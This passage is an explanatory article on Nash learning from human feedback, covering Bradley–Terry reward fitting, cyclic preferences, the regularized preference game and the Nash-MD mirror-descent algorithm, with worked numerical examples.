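# Nash learning from human feedback and its mirror-descent algorithms

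## What is Nash learning from human feedback?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is a way of fine-tuning a large language model on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The standard method uses those judgements to learn a numerical score for each response, then trains the model to produce responses that score highly. NLHF skips the score and treats training as a game between two copies of the model, where each copy is trained to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's as often as possible. The goal is a Nash equilibrium of this game, which is a way of responding that no opponent beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method's name and its first algorithm for language models.

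### Policies, preferences and scores

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ,

π(y | x) = π(w₁ | x) · π(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · π(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

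In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy π, where the situations are prompts and the actions are complete responses.

Developers first train the model to predict the next token on a large body of text, and then fine-tune it on example responses to prompts. The model from this second stage, called supervised fine-tuning, usually serves as the reference policy μ, a fixed model that later training should stay close to. To collect preference data, they then show an annotator a prompt and two responses, and the annotator marks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who needs to write to a professor about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite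 apology with a new date, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. Such comparisons usually cost less to collect than example responses, and people find it easier to recognize a good response than to explain what makes it good.

To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, most methods adopt the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and rests on the same idea as Elo ratings in chess. It assumes that each response has a single score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

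P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y'. It is 50% when the two scores are equal and about 88% when y scores two points higher.

Reward-model RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) builds on this formula in two stages. Engineers fit a network r to the comparison data by maximum likelihood, adjusting it until the formula gives the annotators' recorded choices as high a probability as it can. Then they train the policy to

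maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ)

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The second term is a penalty. KL(π ‖ μ), the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts towards responses that are rare under μ. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The reason for having one at all is that annotators typically compared responses not far from what μ produces, so the fitted scores deserve less trust elsewhere. With r fixed, the problem has an exact solution:

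π(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor that makes the probabilities sum to one". Nobody can compute that constant for a real language model, because it requires summing over every possible response, so practitioners approximate the solution by sampling responses and making small updates to the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets round the reward model by running the exact solution backwards. Solving it for r expresses the score of a response as τ · log(π(y | x) / μ(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and score differences are all that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one, DPO therefore minimizes the average over the dataset of

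−log σ( τ · log[π(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x)] − τ · log[π(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x)] )

Training on this loss widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, measured relative to μ. DPO needs no separate reward network and no fresh responses during training, so it is simple to run and takes little compute. However, it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### A cycle that no score can express

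An appendix to the paper by Munos and colleagues shows with three people and three responses what that assumption rules out.

| Annotator | Ranking, best first | y1 or y2? | y2 or y3? | y3 or y1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y3, y1, y2 | y1 | y3 | y3 |
| B | y2, y3, y1 | y2 | y2 | y3 |
| C | y1, y2, y3 | y1 | y2 | y1 |
| Majority | none | y1, by 2 to 1 | y2, by 2 to 1 | y3, by 2 to 1 |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority prefers y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1. This is called a Condorcet cycle in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups decide. For an annotator picked at random, P(y1 ≻ y2), P(y2 ≻ y3) and P(y3 ≻ y1) all equal 2/3.

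A Bradley–Terry score would have to satisfy r(y1) > r(y2), r(y2) > r(y3) and r(y3) > r(y1). The first two inequalities contradict the third, so no scores can satisfy all three, even with more data or a larger network. Psychologists have long argued over whether individual people have cyclic preferences, but disagreement between people can produce this cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent.

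We can still fit a reward model to these data. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fit ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the average probability of beating a response drawn at random from the pool that annotators compared (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). If the three responses turn up equally often in that pool, each has a Borda score of one half. The fitted rewards are then equal, the reward model predicts even odds for every pair, and the exact RLHF solution is μ, so the two-to-one majorities in the data have no effect on the policy.

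The tie also depends on how often each response appears. Suppose y2 appears twice as often as each of the others. Then y1, which beats y2, has the highest Borda score (13/24, against 12/24 for y2 and 11/24 for y3), and reward maximization favours it, although nobody's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a Bradley–Terry score cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting score depends on which policy generated the responses for comparison. One could make the assumption hold in this example by keeping only one annotator's data, so Zeng and colleagues describe the assumption as wasteful of data.

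### The preference game

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, a learned function that takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y', and returns P(y ≻ y' | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. The only structural requirement is that P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) sum to 1, so a response has even odds against itself. Both Bradley–Terry models and cyclic preferences meet this requirement.

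A preference model can start as a language model that is given two responses and asked which is better, and is then trained on human comparisons by supervised learning. The training loss is cross-entropy, −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x), which is small when the model gave the annotator's choice a high probability and very large when it gave that choice a probability near zero. For the pair y1 and y2 from the table, two annotators in three choose y1. If p is the model's probability that y1 wins, the average loss is −(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3, the true share. This minimum is the same however often the pair appears in the data, so in this ideal case a preference model does not depend on the sampling pool as a reward model does. With finite data some dependence remains, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, because the learned probabilities will be less accurate for the kinds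 of response that annotators seldom saw.

Policies can be compared in the same way as responses. Let P(π ≻ π') be the average of P(y ≻ y' | x) over prompts x, over responses y drawn from π and over responses y' drawn from π'. It is the win rate of π against π'. The preference game has two players who each choose a policy: the first receives P(π ≻ π') and the second receives P(π' ≻ π). The objective of NLHF is to find

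π⋆ = argmax over π of [ min over π' of P(π ≻ π') ]

The inner optimization in the formula finds the opponent π' against which a candidate π does worst. The outer optimization then selects the candidate whose worst case is best.

The theory relies mainly on this game being constant-sum and symmetric. It is constant-sum because the two players' win rates always add up to one, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. It is symmetric because both players choose from the same set of policies and face the same preference model, so swapping their policies swaps their payoffs and neither player's position gives an advantage.

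For constant-sum games with finitely many options, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It applies when players may randomize, and it states that the max-min value equals the min-max value, so a player loses nothing by having to commit to a randomized strategy before the opponent does. In a symmetric game one can also work out what the common value is. Any policy has a win rate of exactly one half against a copy of itself. An opponent can always choose that copy, so no policy has a worst case above one half, and the max-min value is at most one half. Now look at the same fact from the other side. Whatever policy the opponent commits to, copying it secures one half, so the min-max value is at least one half. The theorem makes the two values equal, which leaves one half as the only possibility. Hence there is a policy π⋆ with

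P(π⋆ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every policy π'

When both players use π⋆, neither can gain by switching to something else, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The equilibrium policy has to randomize when preferences form a cycle. In the three-annotator example, a policy that always answers y1 loses two times in three to one that always answers y3, and each of the other two fixed answers loses just as often to another response. A policy that gives each response probability 1/3 has a win rate of exactly one half against every opponent. A language model can represent this mixture because it is a probability distribution over responses. If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, that response has the highest score, so without a penalty the game and the reward model lead to the same answer.

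The equilibrium policy is guaranteed only to win at least half the time, so it may merely tie with an opponent. The preference model decides which response wins, so the policy inherits that model's errors. The theorem also gives no practical way to find π⋆. A linear program could find it for a short list of candidate responses, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list. Training therefore has to approach the equilibrium step by step, usually with a KL penalty on both players for moving away from μ, which makes the equilibrium unique.

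### Mirror descent, and what it means to converge

Most of the step-by-step methods descend from mirror descent, an optimization technique that Nemirovski and Yudin set out in a 1983 book. The idea is to improve the payoff while staying close to a given policy. With KL divergence as the measure of closeness, and with the current policy πₜ serving both as the opponent and as the policy to stay close to, one step is

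πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π ‖ πₜ) ]

This has an explicit solution:

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

The notation omits the prompt because the update is the same for every prompt. P(y ≻ πₜ) is the win rate of the response y against a response drawn from the current policy. The update multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its win rate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Responses that win more often than average gain probability and the rest lose it, and the step size η controls how fast. Training a policy on comparisons between its own responses, as this update does, is called self-play.

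On the three-annotator cycle, this plain form of self-play keeps circling the equal mixture without settling on it. Suppose the current policy gives y1 probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. The win rates are then 12/24 for y1, 11/24 for y2 and 13/24 for y3, so the step moves probability from y2 to y3. Once y3 is common, y2 does best because it beats y3, and once y2 is common, y1 does best because it beats y2.

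The average of the policies over the whole run still converges to the equilibrium, because deviations in different directions cancel. Classical theory proves this property, called average-iterate convergence, by bounding the regret, which is the amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have outperformed the policies actually played. Munos and colleagues note that for mirror descent with a well-chosen step size, the average regret over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In a constant-sum game, small average regret for both players implies that their average policies are close to equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

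An average policy is easy to store for a small matrix game but much harder to store for a language model. Sampling from the average of a thousand past policies means keeping a thousand sets of weights, each with perhaps billions of parameters, and picking one at random for every response. Averaging the weights into a single network is feasible, but this does not in general average the policies' probability distributions, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies. Much of the work on NLHF therefore aims for last-iterate convergence.

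### Where the idea came from

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports that Germain Kreweras first considered the solution concept in 1965, and that Peter Fishburn independently proposed it in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Social choice theorists call it a maximal lottery, which is a lottery over the alternatives that no other lottery beats in a majority comparison. Halpern and colleagues point out that the NLHF equilibrium and the maximal lottery are the same for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty.

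Machine learning arrived at the same idea through web search. A user's choice between two rankings of results is more reliable than an absolute rating of either, and in 2009 Yue and colleagues formalized learning from such choices as the dueling bandits problem. A learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most early algorithms assumed that one action beats all the others. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues dropped this assumption and instead sought the von Neumann winner, a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. They presented the concept as new, apparently unaware of the maximal lottery. One of their algorithms uses sparring, which runs two copies of a standard learning method against each other, much like self-play.

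Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extended the goal from single choices to sequences of decisions. They give each of two players an independent copy of the learner's environment. The copies interact only through the payoff, which is the probability that a person prefers the first player's sequence to the second's. An equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner of the original problem, so existing methods for solving games apply to learning from preferences. If the preference depends only on the final state, as in text generation, where the final state is the finished response, each player can run an ordinary no-regret algorithm separately. One player's reward is the result of the comparison, and the other's is the opposite result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues' paper as the first to consider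 the learning problem, but that paper cites a 2022 algorithm by Chen and colleagues that had the same goal and required too much computation in general.

Earlier results were theorems about abstract decision problems. Munos and colleagues released their paper in December 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They applied the game to language models, added the KL penalty, proved last-iterate convergence for the Nash-MD algorithm, and used it to train models on a text summarization task. The main algorithms since then are online IPO, direct Nash optimization, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), magnetic preference optimization, extragradient preference optimization (EGPO), Nash Prox, and exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO). Nash Prox comes from *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*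 (2025), and ENPO comes from *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* by Nan, Li and colleagues (2026).

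## Which policy is the equilibrium?

When there are only a few responses, we can work out the equilibrium by hand. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the preference model returns P(A ≻ B) = 0.8, P(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and P(C ≻ A) = 0.6. The preferences form a cycle, as in the three-annotator example, but the majorities are unequal. The table gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

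| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These numbers are slightly more cyclic than a group of people with consistent rankings could produce. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the group's three probabilities would sum to at most 2, but here they sum to 2.1. A learned preference model can still output them, since the two probabilities for each pair sum to one.

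### Solving for the equilibrium

A policy that always gives the same response cannot be the equilibrium, because another response beats it more than half the time. A policy that mixes only two responses cannot be the equilibrium either. If it mixes A and B, for example, an opponent that always answers A ties against A and wins 80% of the time against B. The equilibrium must therefore give all three responses positive probability.

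It follows that all three responses tie against it. A policy's win rate against itself is one half, and that figure is the average of the three responses' win rates against the policy, weighted by their probabilities. At an equilibrium none of the three can exceed one half, so with positive weights all of them must equal one half. Writing a, b and c for the probabilities of A, B and C, this gives

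- A ties: 0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c = 0.5
- B ties: 0.2a + 0.5b + 0.7c = 0.5
- C ties: 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5c = 0.5

Because a + b + c = 1, we can subtract half of that sum from each line. What remains is 0.3b = 0.1c, 0.2c = 0.3a and 0.1a = 0.2b. So a is twice b and c is three times b, and the only solution is

π⋆ = (1/3, 1/6, 1/2)

C is the most common response even though A has the largest winning margin. A's win rate is 30 percentage points above even against B and 10 below even against C, so C has to appear three times as often as B for A to average 50%. In any three-response cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3.

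### Fitting a reward to the same preferences

A Bradley–Terry reward cannot reproduce this table. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A always multiply to one, because the score differences cancel around the loop. In the example, the product is 4 × 7/3 × 3/2 = 14. The mismatch grows with the number of responses. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities, whereas the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For three responses, that is three probabilities against two parameters, and for a hundred it is 4,950 against 99.

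Suppose that annotators see the three pairs equally often and that data are unlimited. Averaged over its two rivals, A wins 60% of the time, while B and C each win 45%. The best-fitting reward gives B and C the same score and puts A above them by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so it predicts that A beats either rival 60% of the time. Compare the fit with the true preferences around the cycle:

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
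|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B beats C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C beats A | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The fit understates every step of the cycle by 20 points, enough to reverse the majority for C over A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the general effect as a pull towards the best transitive approximation, the closest set of preferences without a cycle. It also warns against measuring how cyclic data are by their distance from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, since that model is itself distorted.

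A policy that maximizes this reward without a penalty always answers A, and an opponent that always answers C beats it 60% of the time. A KL penalty with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1 helps very little. The exact RLHF solution still answers A about 97% of the time, and the same opponent beats it 59% of the time.

### Changing the pool changes the reward

Now suppose the pool contains responses A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and annotators compare two responses drawn independently from it. Against this pool, A wins 50% of the time, B 56% and C 48%. The fitted reward is now highest for B, about 0.24 above A and 0.32 above C, although the annotators' preferences between the responses have not changed. The reward maximizer switches from always answering A to always answering B, which loses to A 80% of the time.

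An appendix by Munos and colleagues explains the switch. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood with respect to each score is zero. Working out that derivative gives one condition for every response y in the pool:

P(y ≻ pool) = P_BT(y ≻ pool)

Here P_BT is the preference probability that the fitted scores imply. So the fit matches each response's average win rate against the pool, and a response with a higher average always gets a higher score. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, matching the averages also recovers every individual comparison. Otherwise, a different pool produces different averages and so a different reward.

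Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, derive the same dependence pair by pair, showing that the Bradley–Terry training loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the errors on individual pairs. Each pair's error is the KL divergence between its true and fitted preference probabilities, and its weight is how often annotators saw it. When the three responses are equally common, a third of the comparisons between different responses are between A and B. In the pool with 60% C, only a seventh are, so A's large win over B counts for much less in the fit.

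This is a problem for developers who work in rounds, collecting comparisons on the current policy's responses, refitting the reward and training again. In the example, if the pool is 80% A and 10% each of B and C, C scores highest because it beats A. If the pool is 80% C, B scores highest, and if it is 80% B, A does. Refitting the reward in every round could therefore keep the policy cycling through A, C and B indefinitely. Munos and colleagues argue that developers must completely relearn a reward model when the pool shifts, but can keep a preference model and extend it with new comparisons.

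With finite data, though, a preference model depends on the pool too. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs from the pool that is 80% A. Only about 20 of those pairs compare B with C, so the estimate of P(B ≻ C) has a standard error of about 0.10. An estimate of 0.6 instead of the true 0.7 would not be unusual, and it would move the computed equilibrium to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Under the true preferences, B beats that policy 56% of the time.

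The equilibrium is also less sensitive than the reward maximizer to small changes in the mix of annotators. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people, each indifferent except about one pair: the first type prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2. With equal numbers of each type, the equilibrium gives every response probability 1/3. If the first type makes up 30% of the population and the others 35% each, the equilibrium moves only slightly, to (0.35, 0.35, 0.30). The reward model, fitted to uniformly sampled pairs, scores y1 a little above the rest, so the reward maximizer always outputs y1. If the first type is instead slightly more common than the others, it always outputs y2. This example does not settle whether mixing over responses is desirable.

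### When do the two solutions agree?

In social choice theory, a response that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, and a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists is Condorcet-consistent. Vojnović (2026) notes in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* that maximal lotteries, and therefore the unregularized equilibrium, have this property.

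Reward fitting can rank the wrong response first even when majority preferences contain no cycle. In a modified version of the example, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others more often than not. But if all pairs are equally common, B's average win rate against the other two is 67.5% and A's is only 60%, so the fitted reward ranks B first. A policy that always answers B loses to A 60% of the time.

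If the preferences satisfy the Bradley–Terry model exactly, both problems disappear. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then recovers the true probability for every pair that annotators compare, however often they compare it. Without a penalty or constraint, the two solutions then agree.

With a constraint they can still differ. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for y1, ln 9 for y2 and ln 2 for y3. The scores imply that y2 beats y1 with probability 9/10, that y2 beats y3 with probability 9/11, and that y3 beats y1 with probability 2/3. Left unconstrained, both methods choose y2. Now require the policy to give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2. Two of the policies that remain are

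- the mixture (2/3, 1/3, 0), with an average reward of (ln 9)/3 ≈ 0.73
- always y3, with a reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The mixture has the highest reward of any allowed policy. But y3 beats it with probability

(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 50/99

which is just over one half, and always answering y3 is the best allowed policy in terms of preference. The disagreement arises because a reward is a logarithm of odds and has no upper limit, whereas a win probability cannot exceed one. The high score of y2 raises the average reward by more than it raises the chance of winning.

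A penalty has a similar effect to a constraint. With these scores, a uniform μ and τ = 1, the exact RLHF solution is about (0.08, 0.75, 0.17). If the same penalty applies to both players in the preference game, the equilibrium is about (0.27, 0.42, 0.31). The same τ keeps the policy much closer to μ in the game, where the payoff ranges only from zero to one.

### The regularized game

A KL penalty guards against errors in the preference model, much as it does for a reward model in RLHF. Munos and colleagues add that developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. With the penalty, the payoff to the first player becomes

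P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π' ‖ μ)

The first player chooses π to maximize this quantity, and the second chooses π' to minimize it. The last term does not depend on π, so it does not affect the first player's choice. It applies the same penalty rule to the second player, so that P_τ(π ≻ π') and P_τ(π' ≻ π) still sum to one and the game remains symmetric.

To find the equilibrium, first hold the opponent π' fixed. The first player then faces the ordinary RLHF objective, with the win rate P(y ≻ π') in place of the reward r(y). That problem has a known exact solution:

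π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π') / τ)

So there is exactly one best response to each opponent. When both players use the same equilibrium policy, that policy must be the best response to itself:

**π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ)**

This is the fixed-point equation of the regularized game. The policy π appears on both sides, since the win rate of each response depends on how often the opponent gives the others. For any two responses, the equation is equivalent to

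log[π(y) / π(y')] = log[μ(y) / μ(y')] + [P(y ≻ π) − P(y' ≻ π)] / τ

In this form the normalizing constant cancels. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium, players choose better options more often but do not always choose the best one.

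The equation always has a solution when the list of responses is finite. The function that takes an opponent's policy and returns the best response to it is continuous, and its output is also a probability distribution over the list. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a function leaves at least one policy unchanged, and that policy is an equilibrium. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves existence this way. Munos and colleagues instead use Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem, which applies because the payoff is concave in π and convex in π'.

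The proof of uniqueness in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose two policies v and w both solve the fixed-point equation. Take logarithms and subtract:

log v(y) − log w(y) = [P(y ≻ v) − P(y ≻ w)] / τ + constant

Multiply both sides by v(y) − w(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out because v and w each sum to one. The left side becomes KL(v ‖ w) + KL(w ‖ v), and the right side becomes

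[P(v ≻ v) − P(v ≻ w) − P(w ≻ v) + P(w ≻ w)] / τ = [1/2 − 1 + 1/2] / τ = 0

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so v = w.

The players might still use different policies, π and π', in an equilibrium. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if (π, π') is an equilibrium of the unregularized preference game, then so are (π, π) and (π', π'). The result extends to the regularized game, which is also symmetric and constant-sum. Both policies would then solve the fixed-point equation, so they must be the same. Nan and colleagues rely on this uniqueness for ENPO and credit the proof to Ye and colleagues (2024).

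Without the penalty, there can be many equilibria. Suppose we add a fourth response D to the original example, a paraphrase of A that ties with A and has the same chance as A of beating B and C. Any division of A's probability of 1/3 between A and D is then an equilibrium. With a penalty, only one ratio between their probabilities is possible at equilibrium. A and D have the same win rate against every policy, so the fixed-point equation gives them probabilities in the same ratio as μ does.

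### How far the penalty moves the equilibrium

For A, B and C with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the regularized equilibrium is about (0.437, 0.196, 0.366). Against this policy, A wins 52.2% of the time, B 44.2% and C 50.4%. These figures satisfy the fixed-point equation. For example, the win rates of A and B differ by 0.080, and exp(0.080/0.1) is about 2.23, the ratio of 0.437 to 0.196.

A beats this policy more than half the time, so the policy is not an equilibrium of the original game. This happens because the fixed-point equation lets a policy differ from μ only where win rates differ. With a uniform μ, C can be three times as likely as B only if its win rate is τ · ln 3 (about 0.11) higher. All win rates are equal at the unregularized equilibrium, so that policy solves the equation only if μ already equals it. Some algorithms therefore remove the bias by moving μ during training.

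The bias moves B and C towards their share under μ, which is 1/3, but moves A away from it. B rises from 0.167 to 0.196, C falls from 0.5 to 0.366, and A rises from 1/3 to 0.437. A's probability grows because A wins more often against a policy with more B and less C. Other values of τ give the following equilibria.

| τ | A | B | C | Best opponent | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | always A | 56.4% |
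| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | always A | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | always C | 50.3% |
| no penalty | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | any | 50% |

Vojnović gives a general limit on the bias. At the regularized equilibrium π, the payoff P_τ(π ≻ π') is at least one half against every opponent π'. Moving the penalties to the other side, and dropping the one on π because it only helps, leaves

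P(π ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − τ · KL(π' ‖ μ)

The divergence is largest when the opponent always gives the response that is rarest under μ. If that response has probability μ_min, no opponent can win more often than 1/2 + τ · log(1/μ_min). In the example, this bound is 61%, well above the best opponent's 52.2%.

This worst-case bound is too loose to be useful for a language model. If a response has 100 tokens and each has probability 1/2 under μ, then log(1/μ(y)) is about 69, and with τ = 0.1 the bound is far above 1. The inequality for a particular opponent is more informative. When τ = 0.1, an opponent whose KL divergence from μ is 1 can win at most 60% of the time. Policies near μ therefore can't beat the regularized equilibrium by much, but the guarantee weakens as the opponent moves away from μ.

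The penalty also keeps every response that μ can produce in play. Because win rates lie between zero and one, the fixed-point equation implies

π(y) ≥ μ(y) · exp(−1/τ)

With τ = 0.1, the factor exp(−1/τ) is about 1/22,000, so a response that almost always loses can become very rare but never disappears. A response with probability zero under μ keeps probability zero, however often it would win.

One way to compute the equilibrium is to substitute a guess into the right-hand side of the fixed-point equation and repeat with the result. Vojnović proves that this converges from any starting point when τ is above 1/2, and that each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most 1/(2τ). For smaller τ it can cycle. In the example with τ = 0.1, each substitution enlarges a small error by about 6%, so the guesses spiral away from the equilibrium even when they start close to it.

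## How does Nash-MD find the equilibrium?

Repeated substitution can spiral away from the equilibrium when τ is small, because each step replaces the current policy entirely with a best response. Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent), which Munos and colleagues proposed along with the NLHF framework, changes the policy more gradually. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, its policies converge to the regularized equilibrium for every τ above zero.

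### One step of Nash-MD

Each step has two parts. The first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy πₜ and the reference policy μ:

mₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

The mixing weight β on μ is ητ, the step size times the regularization strength, and must lie between 0 and 1. Apart from a normalizing constant, the log-probability of a response under mₜ is a weighted average of its log-probabilities under πₜ and μ, so mₜ is πₜ moved part of the way towards μ.

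The second part is a mirror-descent step that starts from the mixture and also uses the mixture as the opponent:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ mₜ) − KL(π ‖ mₜ) ]

As with plain mirror descent, the solution multiplies each probability by the exponential of a win rate. Writing out mₜ gives the closed form

**πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mₜ))**

We can work through the first step by hand for responses A, B and C, with a uniform μ, τ = 0.1 and η = 1, which make the mixing weight 0.1. If the run starts from the uniform policy, the first mixture is also uniform. A wins against this mixture 56.7% of the time, and B and C each win 46.7% of the time. The step therefore multiplies A's probability by e^0.1 ≈ 1.105 relative to the others, so the new policy gives A a probability of 0.356 and B and C 0.322 each.

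In the second step, mixing moves this policy slightly back towards uniform, to (0.354, 0.323, 0.323). The win rates against the mixture are 56.5% for A, 45.9% for B and 47.1% for C. C now does better than B because A has become more common and C beats A. The new policy is (0.377, 0.310, 0.313). The table shows the rest of the run and the KL divergence from the regularized equilibrium to each policy.

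| Step | A | B | C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0495 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.0402 |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.310 | 0.313 | 0.0328 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.223 | 0.306 | 0.0084 |
| 20 | 0.471 | 0.186 | 0.343 | 0.0023 |
| Limit | 0.449 | 0.192 | 0.359 | 0.0003 |
| Equilibrium | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0 |

The run overshoots on A, then turns and settles. It does not settle exactly on the equilibrium, because a policy that Nash-MD leaves unchanged must satisfy

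π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ m) / τ)

where m is the mixture of π and μ. The equilibrium condition has π in place of m on the right-hand side. With a fixed step size, then, Nash-MD stops at a best response to a slightly more cautious version of itself. The gap closes as η shrinks, which is one reason the convergence theorem uses decreasing steps.

Unrolling the closed form shows what the mixture does over many steps. For a run that starts at μ with a fixed η, the policy at step T is

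π_T(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( η · Σₛ (1−ητ)^(T−1−s) · P(y ≻ mₛ) )

where s runs from 0 to T − 1. The exponent is a running total of past win rates in which older ones count for less. With ητ = 0.1, a win rate from ten steps before the latest has about 35% of the latest one's weight. Without the mixture, no discount applies, and the win rates from the start of training count as much as the latest ones.

### Why plain mirror descent circles

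That undiscounted total explains why plain self-play circles. Suppose A has been common for a long time. C has built up a large total by beating A, so C keeps growing even after A becomes rare. By the time B's wins against C reverse the trend, the policy has passed the equilibrium.

A calculation makes this exact when the steps are very small and the policy changes smoothly. In that limit, a response's probability grows in proportion to how far its win rate exceeds one half. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator dynamics, to model natural selection. Let π⋆ be the unregularized equilibrium, which is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) in the example. The distance from it changes at the rate

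d/dt KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) = −Σ_y π⋆(y) · [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] = 1/2 − P(π⋆ ≻ πₜ) = 0

The last equality holds because all three responses tie with π⋆, so every mixture of them does too. The policy's KL distance from the equilibrium π⋆ therefore never changes. With three responses, the policies at a given distance form a closed loop around π⋆, and the policy travels round that loop indefinitely.

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved a general form of this for smooth learning in two-player zero-sum games. If some equilibrium gives every option positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Replacing KL divergence with another measure of closeness changes the shape of the path but does not stop the recurrence. If every equilibrium leaves some options out, the probabilities of those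 options shrink toward zero and the players keep cycling among the rest. The path is certain to converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses one option in it. The preference game has such an equilibrium when one response beats all the others, so plain self-play fails only where preferences are cyclic.

Steps of a realistic size make matters worse. For one step of plain mirror descent with step size η, the change in distance is

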